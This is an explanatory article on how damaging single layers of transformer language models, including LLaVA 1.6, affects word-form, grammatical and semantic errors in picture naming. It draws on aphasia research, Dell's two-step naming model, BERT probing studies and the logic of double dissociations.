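# What damage at different layers of a language model does to word form, grammar and meaning

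## Layers, levels of language and naming errors

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Each layer is a block of arithmetic with its own learned numbers, called weights. Researchers can deliberately damage the weights of only one layer, which they call a perturbation, and record the errors in the output. The idea comes from the study of aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. A patient's errors give clues to which step of speaking has failed.

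Picture naming is the simplest case. When a model that accepts images is shown a drawing of a cat and asked for a one-word answer, the intact model answers "cat". After damage it may answer "dog", which is wrong in meaning, "mat", a real word that only sounds similar, or "cag", which is not a word. If early damage mostly produced errors like "cag" and late damage mostly produced errors like "dog", or the reverse, different layers would seem to handle different parts of language. If damage at any layer produced much the same mixture of errors, and layers differed only in how many pictures the model got wrong, the results would not support that conclusion.

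Real outputs are harder to interpret than the cat example. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to single layers of LLaVA 1.6, a picture-naming model with 40 layers. The model named peas "corn" with noise in layer 4 and a tractor "sassd" with noise in layer 23. It also named a pear "Pair". But the noise in the tractor example was also stronger and affected four times as many of the layer's units as in the peas example, so these two outputs can't show whether the layer's depth or the heavier damage caused the difference.

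### How a transformer produces a word

The model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short character sequences from a fixed vocabulary. LLaVA's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries. Byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary by joining characters that often occur together in a large body of text, without taking sounds or syllables into account. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several that the model has to generate one after another.

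The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (5,120 of them in LLaVA). A separate image encoder converts pictures into vectors, which join the word vectors in the same sequence. Each token's vector passes through the layers in turn, and every layer reads and updates it. This running vector is the residual stream.

A layer consists of two parts. The attention part lets the vector of one token draw on the vectors of others, with weights that say how much to take from each. In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on itself and on the tokens before it. This is how the verb after "the keys to the cabinet" can come to depend on "keys" when "cabinet" stands closer. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the layer adds both:

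h_next = h + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h_next the vector that leaves it. Because of the addition, whatever layer 3 writes into the stream is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. If an experimenter silences layer 20, layer 21 still receives a vector, but without layer 20's contribution. If the experimenter adds noise to layer 20 instead, wrong numbers go into the stream, and all twenty or so layers above use them in their computations.

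After the last layer the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model then picks a token, usually the most probable one or a random draw from the likely ones, appends it to the text and runs all its layers again. For a drawing of a cat, "cat" should have by far the highest probability. As Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, words of related meaning come next. Unrelated words are far less likely. A small disturbance that lowers the score of "cat" will therefore tend to produce "dog" rather than "bread", whichever layer it started in.

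Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the total number of layers. Layer 22 of LLaVA's 40 layers, for example, is at 55% depth.

### Sorting the errors

A word-form error is wrong in sound or spelling. *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia* (2022) gives examples in which the speaker swaps a sound ("tat" for "cat"), drops one ("at"), adds one ("scat") or changes their order ("tack"). A meaning-level error is wrong in what it refers to. For "cat", the same study distinguishes a neighbour in the category ("dog"), a broader term ("pet"), a narrower one ("tabby") and a word that is only associated with it ("whiskers"). Intermediate-level errors fall between form and meaning and are mainly grammatical, such as a verb that does not agree with its subject,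 a missing "the" or a wrong ending ("two cat"). Naming a picture takes a single noun, which leaves almost no opportunity for grammatical errors. Naming experiments therefore provide evidence about form and meaning, while evidence about grammar has to come from other tasks.

Much of the clinical work on naming errors relies on the Philadelphia Naming Test, a set of 175 line drawings. *LeCoder* (Hu, DuVal and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that codes these errors automatically. There are eight categories, including "no response", and the paper illustrates most of them with the target "cat".

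| Category | Response to a cat | Relation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | the target or a synonym |
| Semantic | "dog" | real word, related in meaning only |
| Formal | "mat" | real word, related in sound only |
| Mixed | "rat" | real word, related in both |
| Unrelated | "bread" | real word, related in neither |
| Nonword | "cak" | not a word, but close in sound |
| Neologism | "choko" | not a word, and not close in sound |
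| No response | silence, or "can't" | no attempt at a name |

Classifying a real-word error means judging whether the word resembles the target in meaning and whether it resembles it in sound. Both judgements are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Most people would call "cat" and "dog" related, but Hu and colleagues ask about "whale" and "parrot", which are both animals but have little else in common. For sound, the test's guidelines accept a shared first or last sound, a shared stressed vowel, any two shared sounds, or one shared sound in the same position. These rules are generous enough to pass "bit" for "cat", which share only the final "t", so some formal errors will be unrelated words that happen to share a sound with the target. A count of formal errors in a damaged model therefore means little without an estimate of how many would occur by chance. LeCoder replaces the yes-or-no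 rule with a score. It divides the number of single-sound edits needed to turn one word into the other by the number of sounds in the longer word, then subtracts the result from 1. "Cat" and "kitten" score 1 − 3/5 = 0.40, and "cat" and "dog" score 0.

Non-words are harder to interpret, because researchers disagree on how to classify them and on what fault they indicate. *Types of naming errors in chronic post-stroke aphasia* (2018) counted a non-word as a sound error if it kept more than half of the target, and as a neologism otherwise. The study that produced "sassd" classed all non-words as neologisms, while *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, from largely the same research group, kept the two categories separate. Hu and colleagues treat non-words as characteristic of a fault in sound processing, but *The evolution of word retrieval errors during semantic feature-based therapy*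 (2025), a study of 48 bilingual people with aphasia, follows a scheme that traces neologisms to poorly specified meanings. If damage to a late layer produces "sassd", the error can therefore be classed as one of form or of meaning, and that choice changes the conclusion about late layers.

Failures to respond are also hard to trace to one stage of naming. *Facilitating Word Retrieval in Aphasia* (2021) groups them with semantic errors because no word may have become active enough to be selected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a severe fault at any stage could also prevent a response.

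### Dell's two steps

A model of naming by the psychologist Gary Dell underlies these categories. It is a small network with units for features of meaning, words and speech sounds, and its connections carry activation in both directions. *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping* (Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) describes how the model names a cat in two steps. In the first step, the features of meaning that belong to cats receive a jolt of activation, which spreads with some random noise through the whole network. After a fixed time, the most active word unit is selected. In the second step, that word unit receives a jolt, activation spreads again, and the most active sound units are selected.

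Errors at the first step are always real words, such as "dog", "rat", "log" or "mat". Errors at the second step are typically non-words such as "cag", but a slip among the sounds can also produce "mat". A formal error such as "mat" can arise at either step, so it is weaker evidence of a fault in sound assembly than "cag" is. It can arise at the first step because the connections run both ways, and the sounds of "cat" activate other words that contain them before a word has been chosen.

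The model represents brain damage as weakened connections. One number, s, sets the strength of the links between meaning and words, and another, p, sets the strength of those between words and sounds. Martin and Dell (2019), in *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, give 0.04 as the normal value of both. With these values, the model names 97% of pictures correctly and makes 2% semantic and 1% mixed errors. Many non-words and formal errors with few semantic errors suggest a low p, while many wrong real words with no non-words suggest a low s. Dell and colleagues estimated s = 0.005 and p = 0.018 for one patient, who had named 20% of the pictures correctly and produced 26% non-words and 29% unrelated words. The model gave 21%, 26% and 20%, close to the patient's first two figures but well below the third. Across a group of 94 patients, the model accounted for 94.5% of the variance in error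 patterns, though it did not fit a few individuals.

Yang and colleagues object that the argument is circular because the designers of such models built in the two steps, so a good fit is not independent evidence that people have them. The models also have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 words. The objection has force, but the models could have failed to fit the patients' data, and for some patients they did. Other theories draw the boundary differently. In Indefrey and Levelt's account, for instance, processing runs in only one direction. The two-step model's inability to produce silence matters more for work on damaged language models, because they often give no answer. To work around this, Martin and Dell distribute trials with no response among the patient's other error types.

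A transformer also has nothing like the sound units, since it produces tokens. When "cat" is a single token, the model chooses and spells the word in one step. A separate spelling step is possible only when a word takes several tokens. The idea that carries over from Dell is that a system that starts from meaning and ends in speech should settle the word before its form.

### The pipeline in BERT

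Research on language models suggested the opposite order, because it began with models that process text rather than generate it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides and does not write continuations. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied which linguistic information BERT's vectors contain at each depth. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the model's vectors, while the model itself stays frozen.

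The researchers located the information in two ways. In one, the probe could draw on a mixture of all the layers, and they computed the average layer Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, where s_ℓ is the share that the probe learned to give layer ℓ (this s is unrelated to Dell's). In the other, they gave the probe the bottom layer, then the bottom two and so on, and noted which additions raised its score. Information about parts of speech appeared in the lowest layers, followed by the structure of phrases and sentences, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of them. Other work from the same year placed surface features, such as sentence length, below grammar. Together, these findings led researchers to expect that damage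 to early layers would affect form, damage to middle layers would affect grammar and damage to late layers would affect meaning.

Later studies have given that ordering mixed support. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, recovered it without probes from the words that BERT predicts at each layer, but the layers varied with the word's grammatical category. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) still calls grammar before meaning the emerging consensus for large models, and confirms it in part. However, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found that in Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT, even the information for a single task, part-of-speech tagging, is spread over different parts of the network. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged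 the ordering directly in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*. They re-examined the 2019 probes and concluded that the separation into stages lacked conclusive support. Using their own probe, which also took account of a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, they found stronger regularities than those associated with layer depth.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended the question to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. They trained probes to recover a word's identity ("walk" in "walked") and its inflection (the past tense). Identity was easiest to recover in the first layers, where a linear probe scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Accuracy fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. For inflection, accuracy stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 across all layers in most languages. Inflection is part of grammar, so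 on the pipeline view it should have been easiest to recover at a particular depth.

### Readable is not the same as used

A probe's success shows that the vector contains the information in a form this particular classifier can extract, but not that the rest of the model uses it, as Tenney and colleagues noted of their own results. The residual stream makes this a practical concern. If layer 3 writes the past tense into the stream and nothing cancels it, a probe will find it at layers 10, 20 and 30, whether or not any of those layers uses it. The flat curve for inflection is equally consistent with this explanation and with a model in which every layer works on word endings.

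A probe may also memorise which words carry which label. Li and Subramani checked for this by comparing accuracy on the real task with accuracy on a control task, in which each word gets a random but fixed label. A fall in a linear probe's accuracy across layers can also overstate how much information is lost. Their small neural network recovered a word's identity from deep layers better than the linear probe did, so part of the apparent loss was a change in how the model encoded the word.

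*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the results of probing for syntax do not explain how well models perform on tests of grammar. This suggests that models do not always use the information a probe can read, since otherwise models whose vectors show grammar more clearly to a probe should do better on these tests. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, likewise contrasts probing results with those of behavioural tests, which show clear differences in how easily models handle different grammatical phenomena.

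Damage tests show more directly than probes whether a model uses the information in a layer. Suppose a probe reads the plural perfectly at layer 20, but the model still writes "two cats" after layer 20 is damaged. Then either the model did not need that layer for this plural, or other layers made up for the loss. If the model instead writes "two cat" but is otherwise fluent, the layer contributed to the plural, even if no probe had found the plural there.

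The expected result of such a test depends on whether one thinks of the model as a reader or as a speaker. The pipeline runs from form to meaning, Dell's account runs from meaning to form, and a model that answers questions has to do both within a single stack of layers. Word form could matter near the input, where the model identifies the tokens it receives, near the output, where it selects the tokens it will write, or at both ends, with meaning in between. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* gives some evidence for the input end. It describes linear probes that identify which letters a token contains from its vector before the first layer processes it. In picture naming, however, the model reads the instruction but receives the cat as an image, without the letters of "cat", so any trouble with the form of that word must come from producing it. If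 the task were instead to repeat or continue a printed word, the model would have to both read and write word forms, and damage to the same layer could have quite different effects.

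## What damage to a layer can show about organisation

If noise in layer 10 makes a model call a cat a "dog", that error alone does not show that layer 10 deals with meaning. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they interpret a stroke patient's errors. Their reasoning starts from a dissociation, in which a patient does much worse on one task than on another after damage.

A single dissociation proves little about how a model is organised. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, illustrate this with the example of an injured knee. Someone with the injury may walk normally but have trouble running, because running demands more of the knee, although both activities use it. Similarly, a damaged language model might lose rare words before common ones because rare words are harder, wherever the damage is.

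A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two people with reading disorders. KT read every non-word and every regular word but only 47% of irregular words, while WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words. Difficulty can't explain both cases, because non-words would have to be easier than irregular words for KT and harder for WB. The natural explanation is that reading uses one mechanism for whole words and another for spelling rules, and that each patient had lost a different one. Bullinaria traces the general practice of inferring modules from double dissociations back to Teuber in 1955, and Malharin and colleagues report that most researchers still treat it as the gold standard for initial evidence.

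Two damaged models can show opposite strengths even if both tasks rely on a single shared resource. Suppose one model scores 80% on naming and 60% on grammar, while another scores 20% and 40%. The first does better on naming than on grammar and the second does the reverse, but the first beats the second on both tasks. Different amounts of damage to a shared resource can produce this result if naming holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while grammar declines slowly. Bullinaria calls this pattern a resource artefact. A crossover, in which each damaged model beats the other on one task, is stronger evidence of separate resources. As long as extra damage never improves performance, severity alone can't produce a crossover, because the more heavily damaged model can't beat the other on either task.

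### Lesions in small networks

In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published a network model of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people read "river" as "ocean" and confuse words that look alike, such as "scandal" and "sandals". Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe and extend the model in *Deep Dyslexia*. The original network had 28 units for letters, which fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning such as "has legs". Another 60 "clean-up" units received input from the meaning units and sent output back to them. This loop pulled a roughly correct set of features towards the nearest familiar meaning. The network's vocabulary was 40 short words from five categories, including animals and foods.

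After training the network, Hinton and Shallice damaged one part of it at a time by removing units or connections, or by adding noise to the weights. They accepted a response only if the resulting features were close to those of one word and clearly further from those of any other, and otherwise recorded an omission. Damage near the letters tended to produce visual errors ("cot" for "cat"), and damage near the meaning units tended to produce semantic errors ("dog" for "cat"). But with one exception, every type of damage produced both kinds of error at rates above chance. Even damage confined to the clean-up loop, which had no direct connection to the letters, caused visual errors.

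Damage to a part of a network that works only on meaning can cause errors of form, which matters when interpreting the effects of damage to a language model's layers. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they activate similar features at first, and the network relies on the clean-up loop, which works only on meaning, to separate them. If the loop is faulty, "cat" can drift to the meaning of "cot". The location of the damage still had a large effect on the mixture of errors. In the later networks that Plaut and Shallice trained in a similar way, the ratio of visual to semantic errors differed between damage sites by a factor of 3 to 10.

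Plaut and Shallice also built a network that showed a full double dissociation. It read 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact", and pronounced them by way of their meanings. Concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average, and abstract words had 4.7. After the researchers removed 40% of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units, the network read 23.0% of the concrete words and 10.4% of the abstract ones. When they removed 70% of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units instead, it read 12.2% of the concrete words and 21.6% of the abstract ones. Overall accuracy was about 17% in both cases, so unequal damage can't explain the reversal.

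The network used both the direct route from letters to meaning and the clean-up loop to read every word, so no part of it was reserved for concrete or abstract words. Concrete words, with their many features, engaged the loop strongly and came to depend on it, while abstract words relied more on the direct route. An experimenter who saw only the scores might have wrongly inferred separate stores for concrete and abstract words.

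Damage at one site can also favour either concrete or abstract words, depending on its severity. With only 5% of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units removed, the network read concrete words slightly better than abstract ones (88.7% against 83.1%), but it read abstract words better when 70% were removed.

David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) extended the analysis to individual lesions as well as averages. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the direct route mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up loop mainly impaired concrete words, but damage at either site could produce either deficit. Two lesions of equal size in the same set of connections could therefore form a double dissociation. Plaut concluded that studies of single patients need more caution.

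Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, in which letter units connect directly to meaning units. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and cut between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cutting connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks showed the opposite. Cutting connections among the meaning units impaired mainly concrete words. A network counted as a reversal if its output was even slightly further from the target for concrete words than for abstract ones, so some reversals may be random scatter. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett make that argument about their own single-mechanism network, where the apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve.

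One lesion in Hinton and Shallice's network left 75% of food words readable, against at most 34% in any other category. The effect disappeared in a second version of the network that differed only in its random starting weights. Researchers who damage layers can guard against such chance effects by repeating the damage with many random seeds and comparing averages. Testing several independently trained models is better still.

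### How defenders of dissociation replied

In 1995 Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued that a fully distributed network, in which all units contribute to all items, produces only single dissociations if it is large enough that no individual unit acts as a module. Bullinaria later wrote that Plaut's result differs from theirs more in terminology than in substance. This is a reasonable reading, because the direct route and the clean-up loop are separate parts with different jobs. The double dissociation revealed that there were two parts, but not what they do.

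Bullinaria also reports an exception, in which damage spread over a whole distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular words and rare regular ones, because both frequency and regularity protect words from damage. Frequency could also confound comparisons between grammar and naming in damaged language models, because function words such as "the" are far more common than nouns such as "tractor".

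Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) defended the use of damage on different grounds. They argued that the behaviour of a damaged system still constrains theories of less modular networks, and supported this with two models of parts of the spelling process. Chater was more sceptical, arguing that double dissociation isn't a reliable way to uncover structure in general, so researchers have to judge each case on its merits, with help from other evidence. All of these researchers use damage as evidence, and they disagree mainly about how much the pattern of deficits can establish without a working model of the system. With language models, researchers at least have the complete system and can damage it as often as they like.

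### A double dissociation from two smooth curves

Shallice himself had listed several non-modular systems that can produce double dissociations, among them overlapping processing regions. A version with layers is easy to construct. Let sensitivity be the relative number of errors of one type that a fixed amount of damage causes at relative depth d, written as a fraction from 0 to 1. Suppose that sensitivity follows a bell curve for each type of error:

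meaning(d) = exp(−(d − 0.4)² / (2 × 0.25²))

form(d) = exp(−(d − 0.6)² / (2 × 0.25²))

Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.25 and overlap heavily. At depth 0.2, sensitivity is 0.73 for meaning errors and 0.28 for form errors, and at depth 0.8 these values are reversed. An experimenter who damaged only those two depths, layers 8 and 32 of a 40-layer model, would find a textbook double dissociation even though the curves contain no boundary.

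Two real modules could give exactly the same readings. Suppose that every layer in the lower half has sensitivities of 0.73 for meaning and 0.28 for form, and every layer in the upper half has the reverse. The two arrangements differ only in between:

| Relative depth | Meaning (curve) | Form (curve) | Share of meaning errors, curves | Share of meaning errors, two modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 72% | 72% |
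| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 58% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 42% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 28% | 28% |

Dividing one curve by the other gives a ratio of meaning errors to form errors of exp(1.6 − 3.2d), which falls steadily with depth and passes 1 at the middle. In a 40-layer model, the share of meaning errors therefore changes by at most two percentage points from one layer to the next. With two modules, the share drops by more than 40 points at the boundary and stays flat elsewhere. If each layer yields 100 errors, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 5 points, which is small enough to clearly show a 40-point drop but too large to show a two-point step between neighbouring layers. Damaging the model at many depths, especially around the middle, is therefore more important for deciding between the two arrangements than measuring any one depth very precisely.

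### What each account predicts

If a model contains modules for form, grammar and meaning, damaging any of several neighbouring layers should cause roughly the same mixture of errors, and the mixture should change abruptly at the next module. Damage to two layers in different modules should also cause different kinds of errors, even when the overall loss of accuracy is the same. For example, damaging one layer should impair mostly grammar, and damaging the other mostly word meaning.

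If the layers form a functional gradient, the mixture of errors should shift smoothly from one layer to the next. Damage to neighbouring layers should have more similar effects than damage to distant ones, and damage to most layers should produce every type of error in some proportion. Distant layers can still form a double dissociation, as in the worked example, so finding one isn't evidence against a gradient.

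Third, layers may differ only in how easily damage disrupts them. Every layer would then produce the same sequence of errors as the damage grows. The model might call a cat "dog" under mild damage, "bread" under stronger damage and "sassd" under still heavier damage, before it stops answering. A fragile layer would go through this sequence at lower noise levels than a robust one. If the experimenter plotted the share of each error type against the model's remaining accuracy, the points from all layers would fall on the same curve.

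A sequence like this is plausible because the proportion of unrelated errors in Plaut and Shallice's networks rose with the severity of the lesion. A gradient and a severity effect can also occur together. The curves for different layers would then have a similar shape but would not coincide, and the distance between them would measure how much depth contributes.

### Unequal severity

The same noise setting can barely affect one layer and severely damage another. Using identical settings throughout the model can therefore create an artificial difference between layers.

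To control for differences in accuracy, experimenters can vary the strength of damage at every layer and compare layers at equal accuracy on the same items. Omissions need to be treated separately, because a model that gives the wrong word for 50 of 100 pictures has the same accuracy as one that leaves those 50 blank, but the blanks contain no wrong words to classify. Measurements on LLaVA show how much of the apparent effect of depth remains after layers are matched in this way.

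### Damage that passes through later layers

A fault in layer 4 of a 40-layer model can affect the work of the 36 later layers through the residual stream, so an intact layer may contribute as much to the final error as the damaged one. For example, after a lesion on the input side, one of Plaut and Shallice's networks read "plan" as "tart", apparently by way of "flan". The damage had confused two similar spellings, and the intact output side had then turned a slightly inaccurate "flan" into "tart", which is close in meaning. An observer would have classed the response as unrelated to "plan", or looked for two separate faults.

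Activation patching can separate these contributions. Researchers record a component's output in one run of the model and insert it into another. If they damage layer 4 while keeping all later layers' updates at their values from an intact run, only layer 4's own contribution to the final scores can change. Any errors that persist come directly from layer 4, while those that disappear arose because later layers processed faulty input.

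Some evidence suggests that the problem is limited. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one layer usually affects only a small number of later layers. But they ablated layers by silencing them, and the effects of added noise may spread further.

### Unnatural internal states

During training, each layer learns to process the kinds of vectors that earlier layers send it. Zeroed weights or strong noise can create vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and the later layers' response to them may have little to do with normal processing. If so, the non-word "sassd" may show only how the upper half of a network responds to unfamiliar vectors.

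Even milder interventions can produce unnatural internal states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural internal states with those produced by three common methods, one of which only shifts activations along a single average direction. All three produced states further from natural ones than natural states are from each other, even where the model's behaviour remained highly accurate. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that such divergence can be harmless and describes ways to reduce it. Researchers can replace a component's output with its output on another ordinary input (resampling), or with the value that distorts the model least.

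Even the choice of replacement value needs care, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show with models that judge statements true or false. They pair each statement with a version of the opposite truth value and place every intervention on a single neuron on a scale, λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the activation the experimenter imposes on the neuron, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. Setting λ = 1 gives the neuron its normal activation, λ = 0 gives the midpoint, and λ = −1 gives its activation on the partner statement.

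Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Removing the information about truth means setting the neuron to the midpoint, 4. Setting it to zero does not remove the information for either statement. For the true statement, it gives λ = −4, which pushes the activation far past the value that would signal "false". For the false statement, it gives λ = +4, which exaggerates the original signal.

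Ahmad and colleagues studied single neurons and similarly small components on one task, so their scale doesn't transfer directly to whole layers. The practical lesson still applies to layers. Researchers should use graded damage that stays close to natural activations, and check that noise, zeroing and resampling rank the layers in the same order. If only zeroing produces non-words, they are probably a product of the method.

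### Self-repair

Damage can also have a smaller effect than the damaged part's normal role would suggest, because other parts of the model can compensate. McGrath and colleagues found that after they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss, which they named the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have taught the models to cope with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They also found compensation across ordinary training text, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

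"Repair" suggests that the model reacts to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Suppose that an early neuron adds 10 points to the score of the correct answer and a later neuron, which responds to the same signal, takes 2 away. Removing the signal also removes the later neuron's opposition, so the score falls by 8 instead of 10, without any part of the model having adapted. They describe the later neuron's contribution as a straight line:

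contribution = own + γλ

In this formula, own is the part that doesn't depend on the early neuron's signal, and γ is the coupling strength. When γ is negative, the later neuron counteracts the early one. In the example, own is 0 and γ is −2.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a reliable coupling of this kind, and 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths of intervention predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers had selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. The linear fit also holds only for activations within the natural range. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism explains how models compensate for a whole damaged layer.

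The main danger in comparing damage across depths is that later layers can compensate for damage to earlier ones. An early layer has dozens of layers after it, while the last has none. If later layers restored meaning better than form, damage to early layers would leave more errors of form than of meaning even if those layers contributed equally to both, and the result would look like a functional gradient.

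To detect compensation by later layers, researchers can measure how the damage affects the final scores, first with all later layers fixed at their intact outputs (the direct effect) and then with those layers running freely (the total effect). A total effect smaller than the direct one suggests compensation. Ahmad and colleagues note that the usual way of measuring direct effects becomes less reliable with distance from the output. It therefore works worst for early layers, which have the most layers after them that could compensate. Their alternative is to measure the later components again in the damaged model and see how their contributions have changed. Researchers can also damage a suspected compensating layer together with the original one, but the extra damage needs its own controls for severity.

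## Picture naming with noise added to one layer

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, a group at the University of South Carolina damaged LLaVA 1.6, the 40-layer picture-naming model, by adding noise to one layer at a time. The results differed between studies even though the model was the same. In one study the first layers were the most fragile part of the model, while in another they were unusually resistant to damage. The layers where damage caused the most errors of meaning also varied.

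### The main experiment

Yang and colleagues showed LLaVA the 175 drawings of the Philadelphia Naming Test and asked for a one-word answer to each. The intact model named 158 correctly, and the researchers dropped the other 17 so that any later error would come from the damage. They then added noise to a single layer of Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA. They left the image encoder, the tokens' input vectors and the final scoring step intact, much as a stroke can impair naming without affecting vision.

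Three settings define each lesion: the layer (numbered 0 to 39), the share of the layer's units that receive noise (10% to 100% in steps of 10), and the strength of the noise (ten values). A unit is one of the numbers in a token's vector, and damaging it means adding noise to all the weights that belong to it, in both the attention part and the feed-forward part. The researchers ran each of the 40 × 10 × 10 = 4,000 combinations with 50 random seeds, which changed the selection of units. This produced 200,000 damaged models and about 32 million answers.

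Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, trained a small language model to sort the answers, using 3,160 responses that an expert had labelled. The model agreed with the expert on 89% of responses. That figure may be slightly too high, because the paper gives the same number of responses, 3,160, for training and for testing, although they describe the test responses as held out. The model was weakest on non-words that resemble the target. When the researchers later checked the responses it had classed as non-words against a dictionary, about 9% were real words.

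### How strong the noise is

The noise multiplies each affected weight w by a random factor:

w' = w(1 + ε), ε ~ N(0, σ²)

Here ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and σ runs from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. For example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.65 when ε = 0.3 and −0.2 when ε = −1.4. In the second case, an input that used to raise the result now lowers it.

A weight changes sign whenever ε falls below −1. The probability of that is Φ(−1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It comes to 18% at σ = 1.1 and 31% at σ = 2.0. The weights also grow. Since ε has mean 0 and variance σ², the expected square of a weight is

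E[w'²] = w²(1 + σ²)

which is 2.2 times the original at σ = 1.1 and 5 times at σ = 2.0. Few of the affected weights stay close to their old values. At σ = 1.1, about 35% end up within half of the original value in either direction, and at σ = 2.0 only 20% do.

Even the weakest noise in this experiment therefore drastically changes the weights it reaches, and the mild settings are mild because they reach few weights. With noise on 10% of the units and σ = 1.1, the mean square over the whole layer rises by only 12%, and LLaVA still names 96.5% of the pictures correctly. With noise on all units and σ = 2.0, accuracy falls to 0.6%. No setting changes every weight in a layer slightly, which matters for the comparison with the group's other study.

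### Errors at different depths

Averaged over the noise settings, LLaVA named 20.2% of the pictures correctly with damage to layer 0 and 71.9% with damage to layer 39. A simple explanation is that noise in layer 0 passes through all 39 later layers, while noise in layer 39 only reaches the final scoring step. Later layers may compensate for some early damage, but not nearly enough. Yang and colleagues describe a steady rise in accuracy as the damaged layer moved from first to last, although the text gives means only for these two layers.

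With half the units affected, the researchers reported that the kinds of error varied with the depth of the damage. After damage to layers 0–9, the model mostly gave no usable answer. Semantic errors appeared mainly with damage to layers 17–29. Mixed errors, such as "rat" for "cat", were spread over layers 5–33. Neologisms, which in this study include all non-words, were concentrated in layers 28–39 and at high noise. With damage to layers 25–39, correct answers persisted until σ passed about 1.6.

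Across all settings, as damage to layers 30–39 increased, the answers went from correct to semantic errors to non-words. Damage to layers 0–9 led to non-words and missing answers at lower severity. But early damage also produced some errors that were real words. With the weakest noise in 10% of layer 0, the model called a pen "Pencil". With stronger noise in half of layer 10, it called a tractor "Ideas".

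In this pattern, the middle layers appear to handle meaning and the layers near the output appear to handle word form. However, the maps behind it show each type of error as a percentage of its own maximum, so a bright band for semantic errors marks where they were most frequent, even if they were rare there too. The totals over all settings better show how common each type was, and the table compares them with the average answers of the 278 patients in the study.

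| Response | Damaged LLaVA, all settings | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.9% | 47.3% |
| No response | 27.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-word | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Semantic | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Formal | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Mixed | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The LLaVA column covers 185 pictures, including practice items and those the intact model got wrong, so its accuracy figures are slightly lower than they would be on the 158 pictures used elsewhere. Even so, non-words were about nine times as common as semantic errors.

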